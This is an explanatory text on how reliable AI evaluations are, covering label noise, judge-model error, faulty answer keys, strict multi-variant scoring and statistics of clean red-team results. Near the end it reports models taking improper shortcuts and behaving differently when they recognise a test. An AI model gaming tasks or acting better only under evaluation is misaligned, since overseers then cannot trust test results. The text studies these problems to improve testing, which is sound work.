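Noise in the training labels can make clean accuracy a misleading guide to accuracy on shifted data, even if every test label is correct. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, and corrupted training labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had fitted every training label, including the false ones, those with higher clean accuracy did worse on shifted data. Networks with higher clean accuracy did better on shifted data when there was no label noise and, to a lesser extent, when they had not fitted all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

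A model can memorise a false label only by using features that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 irrelevant features, and a shift lowers each feature by 0.5. The classifier's score then falls by 5. If the scores of correctly classified "plus" points never exceed 2, all of them are now misclassified. With only 20 such features, the score falls by 1 and many points are still classified correctly. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for random shifts. In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data, because the number of false labels to memorise also grew.

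A noise rate of 0.5 is far higher than in most real datasets, and on coloured MNIST digits the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy turned negative only at the higher noise rates tested. The result is therefore a reason to check accuracy-on-the-line separately for models that have memorised noisy labels, but it doesn't show that accuracy-on-the-line usually fails for them.

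Memorising false training labels also makes a model easier to attack. If a test point has 50 training points within the attack budget and 5% of training labels are false, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 has a false label. A model that reproduces all its training labels misclassifies that training point, so the adversary can cause an error by moving the test point onto it. Ordinary test points rarely land exactly on a mislabelled training point, so clean accuracy may barely fall.

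Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove that if the inputs lie in a bounded region and the training set is large enough, any classifier that fits all the noisy labels has an adversarial risk of at least 25%. For images, the required training set is enormous because they have so many dimensions that few are close neighbours. They roughly estimate that the theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ MNIST digits, although earlier experiments had found the effect with 50,000. They also prove that the requirement cannot be much lower for arbitrary classifiers, so the effect in practice must depend on how neural networks fit false labels.

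The type of label noise also affects adversarial robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks until they fitted either human labelling errors or random errors at the same rate, about 9% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. On both datasets, random errors made the networks more vulnerable than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted human errors was almost as robust as one trained on correct labels. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few test images near them for an adversary to exploit.

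## Choosing test prompts for language models

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A language model writes a response, z, to a prompt, x, and usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. The tester therefore needs a scoring rule, s(x, z), which is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other. The risk on a distribution of prompts is then

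$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim f(\cdot\mid x)}\big[1 - s(x,z)\big]$$

All three constructions have counterparts in language model prompts. An adversary replaces a prompt with one that makes the model fail, rewordings and real user traffic change which prompts occur and how often, and a faulty answer key changes s.

### No agreed distance between prompts

For images, a tester can limit an adversary to changes of 8/255 per pixel value, but prompts have no equivalent limit. Adding two letters to "Is it safe to take these pills together?" gives "Is it unsafe to take these pills together?", which reverses the correct answer. "Can I have both tablets at once?" shares no words with the original but has the same meaning. A limit on the number of changed letters would allow the first change and forbid the second. A tester could instead compare the numerical representations that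 a language model computes for the two sentences, but the model's mistakes about meaning would then lead to mistakes in the perturbation set.

Real attackers don't have to stay close to a starting prompt. Someone who wants content that a model should refuse to give can reword the request, add misleading context or spread the request over a conversation. The attack succeeds if the response contains that content. Tests of such attacks, known as red teaming, therefore usually fix the attacker's goal and resources instead of a maximum distance from the starting prompt. As with images, failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that none exists.

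### Several acceptable answers and a model as judge

Many questions have more than one good answer, and a rule that accepts only the reference answer marks the others wrong. Testers often have a second language model judge the responses, which introduces errors of its own. Let r be the probability that the judge rejects an acceptable response, and g the probability that it accepts an unacceptable one. A model with a true success rate a then has a measured rate of

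$$m = (1-r)\,a + g\,(1-a)$$

If r is 1% and g is 5%, a model with a true rate of 98% has a measured rate of 97.1%, and a model with a true rate of 90% has a measured rate of 89.6%. As with symmetric label noise, the gap between the models shrinks but their ranking is still correct.

The models' ranking can change if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose the judge rejects 1% of model A's acceptable responses but 6% of model B's, because B has an unusual style. If A's true rate is 92% and B's is 96%, A's measured rate is 91.5% and B's is 90.4%.

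### Wrong answers in the key

Answer-key errors particularly affect expert-level tests because few people can check the answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84% with this key.

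With so few questions, the 95% interval for the share of wrong answers is about 10% to 25%. The researchers had also selected text questions that required multi-step reasoning, so the share may differ in the rest of the exam. The exam's builders had kept only questions that leading models of the time failed. This kind of filtering raises the share of wrong reference answers, as it did with ImageNet.

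Correcting the answer key cannot fix every question. The researchers dropped another 11 questions during labelling, some of them for being inconsistent. Three described imaginary physics too loosely to have a single answer.

### Humanity's First Exam

Even with a sound key, the score depends on how the tester combines answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, test models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the test in four steps:

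1. They wrote questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries.
2. They wrote four variants of each question by changing names, word order or layout. The task stayed the same, but the correct answer could change. Each variant also had to make at least one of seven models fail.
3. Four people tried each original question. The researchers kept 251 of the 315 families (an original and its variants) because at least three people had solved the original.
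4. An audit removed another 115 families for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that altered the task. The researchers then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts, or 544 prompts in all.

The audit rejected 46% of the families that people had found easy. It could reject a family because of its original question alone, so the share of faulty prompts may have been lower. Even so, the rejection rate shows that a failure screen requires a lot of checking.

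Each model answered each prompt six times. The ordinary score is the share of all answers that are right. The stricter score starts from the chance that four answers, drawn at random from the six without replacement, are all correct. With c correct answers, this chance is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

which is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. A family's score is the product of these chances over its four prompts, and so estimates how likely the model is to give 16 correct answers in a row.

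| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five models that do best under the stricter rule, listed first in the table, score 96% to 98% on a single try but average only 86% under that rule.

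The stricter rule changes how much each answer counts. In the single-try score, each of a model's 3,264 answers is worth 0.03 points. Under the stricter rule, the first wrong answer in an otherwise perfect family lowers that family's score from 1 to 1/3. This lowers the overall score by 0.49 points, 16 times as much as a wrong answer does in the single-try score. A second wrong answer to the same prompt takes off 0.20 points and a third takes off 0.05. The family's score is then zero, so further errors in it have no effect. A model whose errors are concentrated in a few families can therefore score higher than one that makes the same number of errors across many families.

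Gemini 4 Carbon does slightly worse than GPT-6.1 Sol on a single try but slightly better under the stricter rule. The margins of error are much larger than these differences, so this reversal is not evidence that Carbon is more reliable.

If GPT-6 Astra's errors were spread randomly across prompts, its single-try accuracy of 96.8% would give a stricter score of only 59% (0.968¹⁶). Its actual score is 83.4%, because its errors are concentrated on certain prompts. Averaged over all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. The rest came from prompts that it got wrong only sometimes, which are the only ones where trying again helps.

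### How far to trust the stricter score

Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors are on about 11 prompts that it almost always gets wrong. These errors may reflect real weaknesses, but wrong reference answers would produce the same pattern. In one family of four prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but made few errors on the other three, although a manual review had found nothing wrong with that variant.

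The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, may also have made mistakes. If a judge rejected 1% of correct answers at random, even a perfect model would score only 85% under the stricter rule. The actual rate of such errors seems much lower. When Kelly and colleagues had another model check the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3% of them as possibly right, or about 0.3% of all answers. This check could not find wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

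A score also depends on the model's settings and on what counts as a failure. With less reasoning before each answer, GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 97.8% to 94.9% on a single try, but from 92.4% to 74.3% under the stricter rule. Refusals counted as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points under the stricter rule. Counting them this way is reasonable for harmless questions, but a refusal may be the correct response to a dangerous request.

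A prompt was included only if some model failed on it, so the average of 86% doesn't estimate how often these models handle everyday requests reliably. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that 16 of the 18 models came out after data collection ended. The prompts therefore weren't selected for those models' own failures, though newer models may share weaknesses with their predecessors.

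The standard is also stricter than the one for people. People working without tools answered the original questions in the final test correctly 90.8% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and the variants equally hard, they would get all four prompts in a family right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each.

As with robust accuracy, one failure can make the whole test point count as failed. But every model gets the same four wordings, and nobody searches for the worst one. Adding wordings or repeats could lower the score but never raise it, so their number affects the result much as an attack budget does.

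### What a test without failures shows

When a single failure could be very serious, testers hope to find none at all. Suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability p on each test prompt. The chance of no harmful responses in n independent trials is

$$\Pr(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1% would pass all of them only about 0.5% of the time, but one with a harm rate of 0.1% would do so 59% of the time. The last column below gives the number of prompts needed to reduce the chance of passing them all to about 5%.

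| True harm rate | Clean result with 520 prompts | With 2,100 prompts | With 10,000 prompts | Prompts for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | below 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 37% | about 30,000 |

To derive the last column, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

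The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A service that handles a million such requests a day could still produce up to about 5,700 harmful responses daily.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those in deployment, and the result must generalise beyond the particular prompts used.

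Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs about the harm rate. If rates of 1% and 0.5% seem equally likely beforehand, 520 clean trials reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to 44%. The same benchmark can therefore provide useful evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

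Kaur adds that for common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At the higher pair of rates, however, both results favour the safer model, because the two rates predict about 5.2 and 2.6 failures in 520 trials and one failure is fewer than either. By Kaur's formulas, when one candidate rate is half the other, the two results favour different models and the clean result is the stronger evidence only if the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

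### Counting independent trials

The formula for a clean result also assumes independent trials, but benchmark builders often write many prompts from the same template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones, and the chance of a clean result at a harm rate of 1% rises from 0.5% to about 6%. Kaur calls this a rough approximation. A correlation of 0.1 is plausible, since Kelly and colleagues found correlations between 0.09 and 0.20 within their families, though for easy questions instead of harmful requests.

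Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that the graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but counted prompts, which gives a rate of 1.2%. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if all five responses to each were harmful. The rate per response is more relevant to deployment because users receive individual responses.

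The value of p depends on the scoring rule. A judge that also flags borderline responses will find more failures, so a smaller test may be enough to detect them. But the result then covers a broader category of harm, including milder cases.

### Prompts from real use

Kaur checked whether benchmarks resemble ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity in word use was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. This gap is unsurprising because most people don't ask chatbots for harmful content. Kaur notes that the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

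The upper limit of 0.57% applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark. A model that fails only in a language the benchmark omits can pass every test and still fail for a third of its users, if a third of them write in that language.

Taking prompts from real traffic makes the test more representative but leaves fewer harmful requests in it. Suppose one request in 1,000 seeks harmful content and the model complies with 1% of those. The overall harm rate is then one in 100,000, and a tester needs about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response. Testing harmful requests separately takes only 299 prompts for the same chance, and the tester can multiply the measured compliance rate by those requests' share of the traffic to estimate the overall harm rate. But this requires finding harmful requests in the traffic and sampling them fairly. A filter that recognises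 only obvious harmful requests will leave disguised ones out of the test.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use. They studied agents (models that carry out long tasks) that encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models succeeded less often in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in comparable real situations. The models' beliefs about a test's purpose seem to explain part of this gap. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

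A model can also look better when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the benchmark measured agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The results come from a single test environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

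Models often consider whether they are being tested, even without a hint. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this in 96% of runs in a pre-deployment test behind the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models that recognise a test may behave differently in deployment. Any clue that reveals the test is also a difference between test inputs and deployment inputs, which undermines the assumption that test inputs are representative.

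### Attack success rates from different procedures

The third condition, generalisation, fails if a model has learned to refuse particular phrases instead of harmful content. Kaur therefore recommends reporting how consistently a model responds to requests with the same meaning, and how much more often unfamiliar kinds of attack succeed than familiar ones.

Attack success rates from different procedures are hard to compare because each depends on the prompts, the number of attempts, the attacker's resources and the scoring rule, as well as on the model. In a hypothetical example, two teams test two models and count an attack as successful if any attempt works.

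| | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts per goal | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Model B | 2% | 50 | 64% |

Each attack attempt is one-fifth as likely to succeed on model B as on model A, but B's reported attack success rate is more than six times as high (assuming independent attempts). With 50 attempts, A's rate would be over 99%. Even if both teams made the same number of attempts, one team's judge might count a vague answer as harmful while the other's required usable detail. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrated this problem with survival rates over different numbers of years.

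A high success rate against unsafe models doesn't make a procedure informative either, because the meaning of a failed attack also depends on how often the procedure succeeds against acceptable models. Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers those odds only by a factor of 1.5 (0.15/0.10).

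If an attacker chooses each prompt based on the previous responses, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A tester can estimate how often a procedure succeeds against unsafe models by running it on a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, because the tester first has to know which models are acceptable.
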